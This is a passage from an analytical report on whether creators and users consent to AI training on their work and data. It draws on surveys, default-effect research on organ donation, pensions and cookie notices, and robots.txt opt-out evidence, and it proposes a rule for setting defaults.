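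Some of the authors who were open to licensing thought training was inevitable and wanted to be paid for it. Others hoped it would spread their ideas or make the models more accurate. The payments they had in mind ranged from pennies to hundreds of thousands of dollars per book. Several preferred deals for models that are publicly controlled and serve the public good.

Most of the MIT Press authors wanted credit when their work significantly informs an answer. This makes sense in a profession that relies on citation, but it is hard to do because a model trained on a huge amount of text produces sentences without links to particular sources. Systems that look up documents while answering can cite them. An author who insists on credit may therefore, in practice, be refusing ordinary training while accepting the use of the same book in an AI search tool.

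ALCS's results fit with this. Academics were the least worried of the main groups of writers, with 68% concerned about AI training on their works, compared with 82% of journalists and scriptwriters. Of all the writers, 87% wanted credit, but 96% would still want payment if they got no credit. One writer cared more about the right to refuse than about payment, while another preferred acknowledgement to money.

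In a survey by Lovato and colleagues, artists disagreed about what compensation would be fair for AI training on their art. About 37% chose a flat fee or a share of someone's profits, while 17.6% said they would donate their art and 4.7% said they didn't need to profit. Another 22.8% didn't need to profit themselves but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either, and 5.8% wanted nobody to profit.

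Lovato and colleagues add up the four groups who did not ask for money and describe the resulting 51% as people who care about who profits, but only 28.6% of the artists chose an answer objecting to someone else's profit. A policy that offers only payment would not address their objection. Some of them might let a university or a non-profit use their work for free.

Only 9% of these artists were uncomfortable with every option on the list, far below the 79% in Australia. Differences between the questions would widen this gap. The Australian authors first had to decide whether to allow training at all, while the artists were asked which compensation was fair and could refuse only by rejecting every choice. The people surveyed also differed. In 2023, Lovato and colleagues recruited anyone over 18 who identified as an artist or worked in a related field. In that group, 62% saw AI models as a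 threat to art workers, 45% saw them as a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements.

Open-source programmers might mind even less, because they publish code for others to reuse. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The project trained models on The Stack, a collection of public code under licences that allow broad reuse, and let programmers check for their own code and have it removed. Most of the developers it surveyed were neutral to positive about training on such code, but some who had opted out would have preferred an opt-in.

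Affected developers expressed the same preference in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025). They did not think they should be responsible for removing their code from The Stack. The paper acknowledges that asking first would be difficult, because a dataset can draw on millions of repositories whose owners may not have left contact details. People can evidently approve of a use and still dislike being included by default. The Stack left out programmers who had chosen more restrictive licences, so the developers it included were probably more open than most to having their code reused.

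### What happens when the terms change

Experiments that offer different people different terms and compare their answers can show which terms matter most, unlike surveys that ask about "AI training" in general. The closest recent experiments concern other uses of data. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) presented people who take paid online surveys with scenarios about taking part in research alongside AI, varying the sensitivity of the data, the AI's autonomy and the pay. People were much more willing to take part when sensitivity and autonomy were low and pay was high. They viewed the reverse combination more negatively, though a notable share would still have taken part. Because that comparison changes all three terms at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

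*Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) concludes that a marketplace for personal data can make people more willing to share it at low prices. In its first study, users of X answered questions about sharing their data with university researchers, whom many people may trust more than an AI company. A developer can't use either experiment to price a novel or a photograph, but both suggest that some people who refuse to share their data would accept a different offer.

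ALCS did vary one term, the type of use. Besides the training licence, it asked about a licence that would let people include a writer's work in an AI prompt, for example to summarise a chapter. Support for the prompt licence was 54%, compared with 48% for the training licence, and opposition was 10%, compared with 17%. In New Zealand, support and opposition each differed by only three percentage points between the two kinds of licence. The type of use seems to make only a small difference when the question is this abstract.

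*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) proposes dividing consent further, into separate permissions for training a model, for the ways a work can influence the model's output, and for distributing that output. It argues that permission for training alone requires too much trust, because the rightholder has to rely on the developer to keep to the agreed terms indefinitely. Many writers would probably use these separate permissions. Among ALCS's respondents, 71% worried about AI copying their style, and some of them might accept training if the developer could reliably prevent that.

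Consent can also depend on time. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, including after they had left the company, and their decisions about consent could change as the technology advanced. Survey answers reflect opinions about the models of the time, so a person who said yes in 2024 may no longer agree when a developer wants to train a far more capable model.

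### The UK consultation

In its consultation on copyright and AI, the British government asked what the law should be, and anyone could reply. The consultation therefore measured something different from these surveys, though it often appears alongside them. It ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

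The percentages come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) and cover only the 10,112 people and organisations who used the online form.

| Option | Support among online replies |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Exception for data mining, with an opt-out | 3% |
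| Exception for data mining, without an opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

More than 3,000 of the responses used template letters or answers that interested organisations had circulated, but this makes little difference to the 88% figure. Even if 3,000 template replies had all come through the online form and all backed compulsory licensing, removing them would leave that option with about 83%.

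The bigger problem is that respondents selected themselves. Most responses came from rightholders and the creative industries, while most of those from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. The 88% therefore depends on how many people each side got to respond, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the British public, or even about British creators who did not respond.

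The 3% support for an exception with an opt-out also reflects opposite complaints. Many in the creative industries thought opting out would be impractical and a broad exception would undermine the value of their work. Some AI developers and researchers disliked the proposal because it was stricter than the rules in other countries. The consultation is a good source for these objections but doesn't reliably show how common they are.

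### What Meta's users said

For the noyb poll, the Gallup Institute questioned 1,000 Meta users in Germany in June 2025, shortly after Meta had been due to start training AI on European users' public posts. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, and 66% did not. Men were more willing than women (10% versus 4%).

The noyb poll has the best sample of any survey here, but its question favours the sponsor, because people who don't much care either way would not say they want a company to use their data. noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action. It commissioned the poll to challenge Meta's claim to a legitimate interest, which depends partly on what users can reasonably expect. noyb's headline figure of 7% shows that enthusiasm is rare, but the other 93% includes people who are indifferent, so the 66% is the better measure of opposition.

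The poll also found that 27% had not heard of Meta's plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% recalled Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Some of those who didn't recall a notice will have seen it and forgotten, so these figures don't measure how many people Meta failed to reach.

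noyb estimates from the poll that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard of the plan. That number is shaky, since it assumes that the rest of the EU resembles Germany, and 27% of the 274 million users that noyb counts would in fact be 74 million.

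## How strongly do defaults shape consent?

Defaults have a large but unpredictable effect on what people agree to. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the share of people who end up with an option is about 27 percentage points higher on average when they have to refuse it rather than ask for it. Some studies find no difference, and others find a far bigger one. The effect on consent to AI training is probably at the upper end, because many people affected never see the question.

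### Why people stay with the default

A default effect is the difference in the share of people who end up with an option when it is the default versus when they have to choose it. Psychologists usually explain it in three ways.

Switching away from a default takes effort. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, then started requiring a notarised statement. Someone who would happily tick a box might never get round to seeing a notary.

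People also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, so its influence depends partly on trust. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice. A novelist who thinks AI companies have stolen books is unlikely to take their default settings as good advice.

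Finally, people treat the default as what they already have. An employee enrolled in a pension may see leaving as giving up savings, while one who isn't enrolled may see joining as a pay cut. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so both employees keep the default.

Recommendations and reference points can influence only people who know they have a choice, and few chatbot users in the British survey knew they had one.

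### Organ donors

The best-known evidence comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who published an experiment and a comparison of countries in 2003. In the experiment, 161 people imagined having just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not organ donors unless they agreed to be, others read that residents were donors unless they refused, and the rest had to choose with no default. Under opt-in, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% under opt-out. Changing the default took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of that gap.

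Among those who had to choose, 79% agreed to donate their organs, which was close to the result under opt-out but not under opt-in. The reverse could easily be true for AI training. If 79% of authors would refuse when asked, as in the Australian survey, an opt-out default would be the one that doesn't match their answers.

Johnson and Goldstein's chart of European countries is more famous than their experiment and easier to misread. It shows organ donation consent rates of 4% to 28% in opt-in countries and 86% to nearly 100% in opt-out countries. The opt-out figures include everyone who has not refused, even people who have never thought about it. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely misdescribing the chart's figures as the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs". If not refusing counts as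 consent, almost 99% of the websites in Lawenda's five-country crawl have consented to AI training.

The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After allowing for factors such as religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Relatives can still object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), also treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant services.

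### Pension savers

Pension enrolment provides stronger evidence because people are deciding about their own money. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that had begun to enrol employees automatically in its retirement savings plan. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that fifteen months after the change, participation was up 48 percentage points among new employees and 11 points across the company.

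The effect on savings is much weaker. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, the policies raised saving by an average of 0.6% of income. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as the early research did, would have given an estimate of 2.6%.

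Part of the shortfall is specific to pensions, because employees change jobs, forfeit employer contributions they have not yet earned, and cash out their savings. But one of the study's findings applies to defaults in general. Employees who had to enrol themselves caught up over time, so automatic enrolment partly just brought forward a choice that employees would have made later.

Many people also refused once the default started to cost them more. An early study found that about 85% of employees accepted automatic increases, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans with data on what happened next, 43% accepted the first increase and only 29% the third. Acceptance may be higher elsewhere. The reported rates for plans run by the investment company Vanguard are 60% to 63%, still well below 85%.

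### How large is the average effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, or the 27 percentage points mentioned above for yes-or-no choices. Forty-six comparisons found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found the opposite effect. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices and less on environmental ones, perhaps because people hold environmental preferences more strongly.

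A dispute about "nudges" has since raised doubts about such averages. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, and setting a default is one example. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across all kinds of nudges. That average is based on 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

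Mertens et al. also found moderate publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues considered the bias severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). When they corrected for it, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

After the correction, a real effect remains more plausible for defaults than for most other nudges. Defaults belong to the category of changes to how options are arranged, where the average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call this evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own check for bias, which suggested that the missing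 studies had larger effects, but they cautioned that such checks can mislead when results vary this much.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless. Maier's group agrees in the *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation is an important issue. Data Colada's objection is persuasive on defaults, because an average that mixes them with reminders and labels is a poor guide to any of the three.

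Default effects seem real despite the dispute. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) lists defaults as one of a few exceptions to the claim in its title. Goldstein co-wrote it, so it is not an entirely independent assessment of the earlier work. But many studies of company records have found that automatic enrolment greatly increases participation in pension plans, and Choi and colleagues accept that finding even though they think the effect on savings is small.

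The 27-point average is still a poor predictor of any particular default's effect. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) found that a default had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had more time.

### Cookie notices

People usually decide about their data quickly, while trying to do something else. Johnson studied such decisions with Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse before he turned to organ donation. In papers published in 2001 and 2002, they found that defaults had a large effect on the privacy policies people chose online.

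More recent evidence comes from cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask visitors to a website for permission to track them. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Utz and colleagues as showing that a notice's design can influence visitors' answers, and reports two new experiments.

In the first study, 228 people in the UK thought they were rating the appearance of eight news websites, each of which opened with a cookie notice. The researchers varied whether "Agree" was already selected, whether its button was blue, and whether people had to click "Manage options" before they could refuse. None of these changes had a detectable effect, because most people agreed even when the notice did nothing to steer them. Overall, people agreed 94% of the time.

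The second experiment reversed the designs to favour refusal, and the rate of agreement among 255 new participants was only 53%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by 2.5. The colour of the button again made no difference.

Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of cookie notices have taught people to click "Agree" automatically, which would leave little room for a design to increase agreement further. If so, the 94% does not show that people want to be tracked. The 53% isn't a reliable measure of their wishes either. Participants said they had fully read only about one notice in ten. When asked later what they had chosen, they were wrong about 15% of their decisions in the second experiment, compared with 3% in the first, so some had probably refused without noticing.

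In both experiments, people felt slightly more in control when one option was hidden behind "Manage options", possibly because the label sounds empowering. A company therefore can't defend a consent screen just by showing that it makes users feel in control.

Under EU privacy law, a preselected "I consent" box does not count as valid consent. That rule doesn't apply to Meta's default of training AI on user data, because Meta relies on legitimate interests rather than consent as its legal basis.

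### What changes when the data is for AI training

Training differs from these cases in ways that affect both how strong the default is and how easily a developer can justify it.

| | Workplace pension | Organ donation | Published work | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Employer can tell each employee | State can write to residents | Developer often has no contact details | Company can ask in the app |
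| Stakes | Part of one's pay | Use of one's body after death | Income, credit and control over the work | Privacy |
| Changing one's mind | Affects future contributions | Possible until death | Affects only future training | Affects only future training |
| Places to act | One employer | Usually one register | Many websites, platforms and crawlers | One setting for each chatbot |
| Who gains from inaction | Mainly the employee | Patients who need organs | Developer and its users | Developer and its users |

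The most important difference is probably whether people notice the choice. Everyone in the organ-donation and cookie experiments saw the question, but many website owners never look at the setting for AI crawlers. That may be why 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites refuse AI crawlers when refusal is the default, compared with at most 2.1% when it isn't. This gap is more than twice the 27-point average.

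Informing people may not be enough to close such a gap. When the Netherlands set up its donor registry in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million. According to Johnson and Goldstein, the consent rate did not change.

The evidence on how much effort matters is mixed. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how hard it was to switch in each study, and found that these ratings did not predict the size of the default effect. But few of the studies had deliberately varied the effort of switching. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, a 2023 analysis of 184 interventions, compared six kinds of intervention and found that changing the effort required had the largest average effect, 0.52 standard deviations.

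The effort of opting out is likely to matter a great deal for published work, because a creator may have to do it on many websites and again for each new work. ai@cam (2025), a University of Cambridge initiative, contributed to a report warning that this burden would fall unfairly on new creators, who often lack the skills and resources to deal with it. A large publisher can pay someone to track crawlers, so an opt-out system will tend to record the publisher's wishes better than a new creator's.

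Delay also matters more in AI training than in a pension plan. Employees in Choi and colleagues' study who joined late could still build up savings, but a creator who opts out late cannot withdraw work from a finished model. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* points out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still offering it in November 2024. A writer who opted out in September 2022 would have had no effect on a model still in use two years later.

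Strong opinions should weaken the default effect, at least among people who know they have a choice. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, concludes that a nudge's influence depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. Creators who object to AI training should therefore be hard to sway with a preselected box. If most of them still end up in the training data, the most likely reasons are that nobody told them or that opting out was too much work.

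Website owners who have actively chosen whether to allow AI crawlers may be the closest equivalent to Johnson and Goldstein's no-default group. Cloudflare reported in 2024 that 85.2% of its customers who took action on AI crawlers blocked them, while 10% allowed them. These figures probably overstate opposition, because people who object have more reason to act. A chatbot company could randomly give new users an opt-in, an opt-out or a question with no default, which would show much more reliably how much of its current consent rate comes from the default.

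### Are pensions and organ donation good models?

In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Ed Newton-Rex argues that the use of opt-outs for pensions, organ donation and marketing emails doesn't justify using them for AI training. Newton-Rex is a composer who led the development of Stability AI's music generator before leaving the company. He thinks an opt-out can make sense if people who don't use it aren't harmed, or sometimes if they get a clear and meaningful chance to refuse. In his view, AI training meets neither condition. It improves a model that will compete with the people whose work it uses, and there is no obvious moment to ask them, whereas a marketing email can include an unsubscribe link.

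A composer who fails to opt out faces very little extra competition as a result, because models trained on everyone else's music would compete with them anyway. The harm can be greater if a model learns to imitate that composer in particular. The default matters far more in aggregate, because it decides whether a developer can use nearly everyone's work or hardly anyone's. Unlike a pension default, which mainly affects the employee who does nothing, a training default also affects other creators, including those who refused.

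The incentives also differ. An employer that automatically enrols its staff in a pension often has to pay more in matching contributions, while a developer that automatically includes people's data gets it for free. Graßl and colleagues cite a test from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which manipulation is objectionable if it serves the manipulator's interests and undermines people's ability to deliberate. By that test, a training default that few people know about comes much closer to objectionable manipulation than automatic pension enrolment does.

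The best reply to Newton-Rex is that better design could fix many of the faults he finds in opt-outs, and that an opt-in has drawbacks too. Pasquale and Sun (2024) share his concern that AI threatens creators' livelihoods, but they propose a streamlined opt-out. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* also favours standardised opt-outs, partly because blanket restrictions on crawlers also affect search and web archiving. It discusses a warning that such restrictions will most harm small companies and research projects, which cannot afford licences. However, it says the damage to research is likely to be smaller in Europe, where a copyright exception protects it.

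An opt-in also excludes people who would have agreed but never got round to it. Johnson and Goldstein acknowledged that any default for organ donation leads to mistakes, because it either misses willing donors or makes people donors against their wishes. Half of the academic authors in the MIT Press survey were open to licensing their books, and a developer that waited for them to opt in would probably miss many.

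This reply is convincing for chatbots, and for publishers and platforms that can contact their members, because they can ask everyone directly and make refusing as easy as agreeing. That would answer Newton-Rex's complaint that there is no clear moment to ask. The reply is much less convincing for the open web. PYMNTS reports that Newton-Rex agrees no technology can reliably find and remove every copy of an opted-out work from a modern training set. If that is right, even a one-step opt-out would leave many copies in the data. An opt-in would avoid most of them, because the developer would skip any page whose owner had not agreed, but a page's owner could still give permission for someone else's work.

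## What can a developer conclude when someone has not opted out?

A developer can conclude very little unless it knows that the person saw the choice, could easily have refused and expected a refusal to count. On the open web, it usually knows none of these things. Some people who haven't opted out are happy for developers to use their work, but there are at least five other explanations.

| Why someone has not opted out | What they would probably answer if asked |
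|---|---|
| Agreement: they are happy for developers to use their work | Yes |
| Indifference: they don't mind either way | Yes or no, without much conviction |
| Ignorance: they don't know about the training or the opt-out | Unknown |
| Inability: they want to refuse, but their host gives them no way to | No |
| Distrust: they expect developers to ignore a refusal | No |
| Fear of losing search visibility: they think refusing would hide their site from search engines | No, if their search traffic were safe |

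Some people object to training but don't opt out because they can't, don't trust developers, or fear losing search traffic. A crawler finds no opt-out on their websites or on those of people who agree to training, so a developer can't tell the two groups apart.

### Artists who wanted to refuse

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how common these explanations are, at least among artists. The researchers surveyed 203 people who share their art online, 87% of whom earned money from it. Over 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites.

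Yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of this group said they would probably use it. Those who hesitated mostly doubted that it would work, worried that it would be hard to use, or wanted to know more. Their hesitation probably reflects doubts about the tool more than tolerance of training.

Of the 38 artists who had heard of robots.txt and ran a personal website, 27 had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file. Only 11 of the 203 artists, or about 5%, had used robots.txt on their own site. Almost all of the artists wanted to refuse, so a developer that relied on robots.txt to identify objectors would have missed nearly all of them.

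Many of these artists had resisted in ways that don't show up in robots.txt. About 120 of them used Glaze, software that alters images to make it harder for AI models to imitate an artist's style. Others posted less of their work, uploaded low-resolution copies or left platforms that offered little protection.

The survey probably overstates how many artists object. The researchers found participants through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, which tends to bring in like-minded people. One of the researchers, Shawn Shan, helped create Glaze, and it is hard to believe that the survey's figure of 59% for Glaze use holds for all artists. Even if far fewer artists object than the survey suggests, their reasons for not using robots.txt would apply to other objectors too.

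Many artists also distrusted AI companies. Among those who hadn't heard of robots.txt, 77% doubted that the companies would respect it. One artist saw no reason why a notice on a website would stop companies that copyright doesn't stop.

To test this, Liu and colleagues set up two websites that barred AI crawlers and recorded visits for six months. Seven of the nine crawlers that visited obeyed the ban, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. The artists were therefore too pessimistic about most of the large developers. But their distrust can still stop them from opting out, so a developer that honours opt-outs may receive fewer because other companies ignore them.

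### What the artists' websites showed

Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites found through the directories of two US artists' associations. On Squarespace, where refusing AI crawlers takes one click, 49 of 293 sites (17%) had done so. Every site on Carbonmade refused them, because the host had put the refusal in robots.txt, which its customers couldn't edit. On ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the sites, none refused them in robots.txt, because the owners couldn't edit the file there either. Wix let paying customers edit the file, but none had, and the researchers found its interface confusing.

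So a developer could learn something about an artist's wishes from a Squarespace site, but almost nothing from a site on Carbonmade or ArtStation. ArtStation is especially misleading because a developer that checked only its robots.txt would see no objection. Yet its terms of service rule out using or licensing its users' content for generative AI training, and it challenges automated visitors to prove that they are human.

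Liu and colleagues contrast the 17% on Squarespace with the 75% in their survey who said they would probably use robots.txt, and suggest that ignorance and poor design explain the gap. That is plausible, but the survey and the website sample cover different people. The association members may have been less worried about AI than artists who chose to answer a survey about it, and people often don't do what they say they will. The survey itself gives better evidence of the same problem, because 11 of its 203 respondents used robots.txt and the researchers had recorded what the respondents wanted.

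Fear of losing search traffic is harder to measure. Google and Apple each use the same crawlers for search and AI training, so a site owner who blocks them entirely may disappear from search results. Both companies let owners refuse only AI training, by disallowing Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, but owners have to know these options exist. Liu and colleagues describe the trade-off but don't estimate how many owners it deters from opting out.

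A website may also have no opt-out because its owner has made a deal with the developer. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites removed their rules against OpenAI's GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI. Those publishers may still object to unpaid training.

### Working back from distorted choices

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a method for estimating what people want when a default has influenced their choices. It compares one group that faces an opt-out with another that faces an opt-in, so each person needs to choose only once. Anyone who goes against the default, by refusing under the opt-out or agreeing under the opt-in, shows a preference that the default didn't override.

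The method makes four assumptions, all of which could fail for AI training:

- The default doesn't change what people want. Some programmers disliked the fact that The Stack included their code without asking, so the default itself was part of their objection.
- The two groups have similar preferences to begin with. Random assignment would ensure this, but a comparison of Squarespace's customers with Carbonmade's would not.
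- People who would choose the same option under either default actually prefer it. This fails if, for example, a misleading description of the training confuses people under both defaults.
- The default never pushes anyone towards the other option. A writer who distrusts a company might reject whatever it has preselected.

Let *r* be the share of people who refuse under the opt-out and *p* the share who permit use under the opt-in. If the assumptions hold, *r* + *p* is the share who would choose the same way under both defaults, and *r*/(*r* + *p*) is the proportion of that group who object. The share of the whole population who object lies between *r* and 1 − *p*.

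Suppose a chatbot company randomly assigns each user one of two defaults. If 10% refuse when the default is to use their data, and 5% give permission when the default is not to use it, then only 15% of users would make the same choice under both defaults, and two thirds of them would refuse. The other 85% would go along with either default, so their choices don't show what they want. The share of all users who object could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone in that group is willing, to 95%, if no one in it is.

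It is a mistake for a company to cite its 10% opt-out rate as the level of opposition, or for a critic to cite the 5% opt-in rate as the level of support, because each is the lowest figure compatible with this evidence.

The range is even wider if some people react against defaults. In the same example, the share who object could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%. At least two thirds of the people unaffected by the default would still object.

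### Why active choosers may differ from everyone else

It is risky to assume that two thirds of the silent users object as well. Goldin and Reck show why, using records from the company whose automatic pension enrolment Madrian and Shea had studied. There, 49.1% of new employees participated in the pension plan when they had to opt in, and 85.9% did when they were enrolled unless they opted out. So 63.2% would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those people preferred to join.

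The employees who followed the default seem to have been less keen to join. When Goldin and Reck adjusted for pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 70.9% of them preferred to join. The estimate fell to 56.1% when they assumed instead that, within each of these demographic groups, people overrode the default only if they had enough to gain. The same records therefore give different estimates, depending on why we assume people stick with the default. The problem is worse in the chatbot example, where 85% of people follow the default, compared with 37% at this company.

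People who make an active choice about AI training could be more or less likely to object than people who don't. They may be more likely to object, because objectors have more reason to act. But opting out takes knowledge and time, and many artists in Liu and colleagues' survey who wanted to block crawlers didn't know how. If such people are common, many objectors have made no choice.

A developer could investigate this by making the choice easier for a random group of users, perhaps with a reminder or a simpler form, and seeing what the additional active choosers decide. Goldin and Reck illustrate this method with invented figures about online privacy. At first, 75% of customers choose consistently, and 53% of those customers prefer to share their data. After the company makes the choice easier, 95% choose consistently, but only a quarter of the additional customers prefer to share. If the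 company had generalised from the first group, it would have expected about twice as many of the additional customers to prefer sharing.

### Asking the silent

Surveys can narrow the range more directly, provided that the developer draws a random sample of people who haven't opted out and gets most of them to answer. In the chatbot example, 90% of users haven't refused under the opt-out. Suppose the company surveys a random sample of them and half respond, with 60% of the respondents objecting. If none of the people who ignored the survey object, the share of objectors among the silent is 30%. If all of them do, it is 80%. Once the 10% who opted out are added, between 37% and 82% of all users object. (These figures ignore sampling error, which a large sample would keep small.)

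That is still a wide range, but much narrower than 10% to 95%. It depends heavily on the response rate. If only 14% had responded, as in the MIT Press survey, the same 60% result would mean that anywhere between 18% and 95% of all users were opposed. A larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the people who don't answer.

The company can narrow the range further by making assumptions about those people. For instance, it could send repeated reminders and check whether late respondents object more or less often than early ones. It should also describe the actual terms of the training, since creators' answers in earlier surveys changed a lot when the question mentioned payment.

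### When to exclude people by default

A developer has to choose a default even if it can't determine how many silent people object. One way is to compare how bad it would be to use the data of someone who objects with how bad it would be to exclude the data of someone who is willing.

Let *q* be the share of silent people who object, *U* the average harm of using an objector's data, and *E* the average loss from excluding a willing person's data. Using everyone's data costs *qU* per person on average, while excluding everyone's costs (1 − *q*)*E*. Exclusion is better when *qU* is greater than (1 − *q*)*E*, which is the same as saying:

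*q* > *E*/(*U* + *E*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad (*U* = *E*), the developer should exclude silent people when more than half of them object. If using an objector's data is three times as bad (*U* = 3*E*), it should exclude them when more than a quarter object.

Suppose 1,000 people have not opted out, but 400 of them object to the use of their data. If losing one willing person's data counts as 1 unit of harm, excluding everyone does 600 units of harm. If using an objector's data is equally bad, using everyone's data does 400 units, so using it is the better default. If using an objector's data is three times as bad, the total is 1,200 units, so excluding everyone is better.

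The next table applies the rule to the chatbot company, assuming in each survey that 60% of respondents object.

| What the company knows | Silent users who object | If *U* = *E* | If *U* = 3*E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opt-out and opt-in rates | 0% to 94% | Unclear | Unclear |
| The rates and a survey with 14% responding | 8% to 94% | Unclear | Unclear |
| The rates and a survey with 50% responding | 30% to 80% | Unclear | Exclude |
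| The rates and a survey that everyone answers | 60% | Exclude | Exclude |

An imperfect survey can therefore be enough to decide whether to use silent users' data. If the company thinks that using an objector's data is three times as bad as leaving out a willing person's, it can decide from the survey with a 50% response rate, even though it still doesn't know whether most silent users object.

*U* and *E* are hard to quantify. The harm to objectors can include lost income, imitation of their style, and exposure of private information. The loss from exclusion falls mainly on the developer and the people who use its models, although some willing authors would also be sorry to be left out. These harms and losses have no common unit, and the developer has an interest in estimating *U* low and *E* high. It should at least publish the ratio it has assumed so that others can dispute it.

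There is one good reason to set *U* above *E*. A developer that wrongly excludes a novel can include it when training its next model, but training on a novel is hard to undo.

The rule also assumes that harms and losses add up person by person. Removing one novel has almost no effect on a model, but removing every novel whose author has stayed silent might have a large effect. *E* should therefore be the loss from excluding the whole group, divided by the number of willing people in it. The developer should calculate *U* in the same way, because authors may suffer more from a model trained on everyone's novels than from one trained on only their own.

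The developer can also set different defaults for different groups. Illustrators probably object more often than shopkeepers, and have more to lose, so the developer could exclude portfolios by default and include product pages. But these defaults can't override anyone's legal right to be asked first.

### Requiring an answer

A developer that can contact people can avoid much of this guesswork by requiring them to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studies a large US financial company that, largely by accident, had required new employees to choose whether to join its pension plan. Until November 1997, they had 30 days to return a form stating their choice. The company then moved to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

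Three months after starting work, 69% of employees had joined under the compulsory form, compared with 41% under the telephone system. The telephone group took about thirty months to reach 69%. Many of these employees had evidently wanted to join but put it off.

The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. After allowing for pay, age, sex and marital status, Carroll and colleagues found less unexplained variation in the savings rates people chose on the compulsory form than in the rates the telephone group had thirty months after joining the company.

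Only 5% of employees failed to return the form, even though there was no penalty. Carroll and colleagues think this was because the form came with legally required paperwork and the personnel department sent reminders. A chatbot company could get a similar response rate by putting the question on its sign-up screen, with neither answer preselected.

A chatbot company that asks users to choose would still need a rule for people who don't answer. The pension company left such people out of the plan but didn't advertise that default. If the chatbot company instead treated a missing answer as permission, it would have an incentive to make the question easy to overlook.

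According to Carroll and colleagues, active choice works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate. A default is better when most people want the same thing, or when they know less about what is good for them than whoever sets it. People disagree about AI training, which favours active choice. Many also know little about it, which would normally favour a default. But the model behind this advice assumes a benevolent planner, and an AI company that wants the data does not fit that assumption well.

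Active choice also has drawbacks, because it takes up people's time and some will answer a question they don't understand. *Nudging to donate organs* argues that compulsory choice is the best way to respect people's judgement about donation, but acknowledges that it is coercive. A single question about chatbot data is a minor imposition, but a photographer who had to answer every AI developer separately might soon click through without reading, as people do with cookie notices.

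### Giving developers a reason to explain themselves

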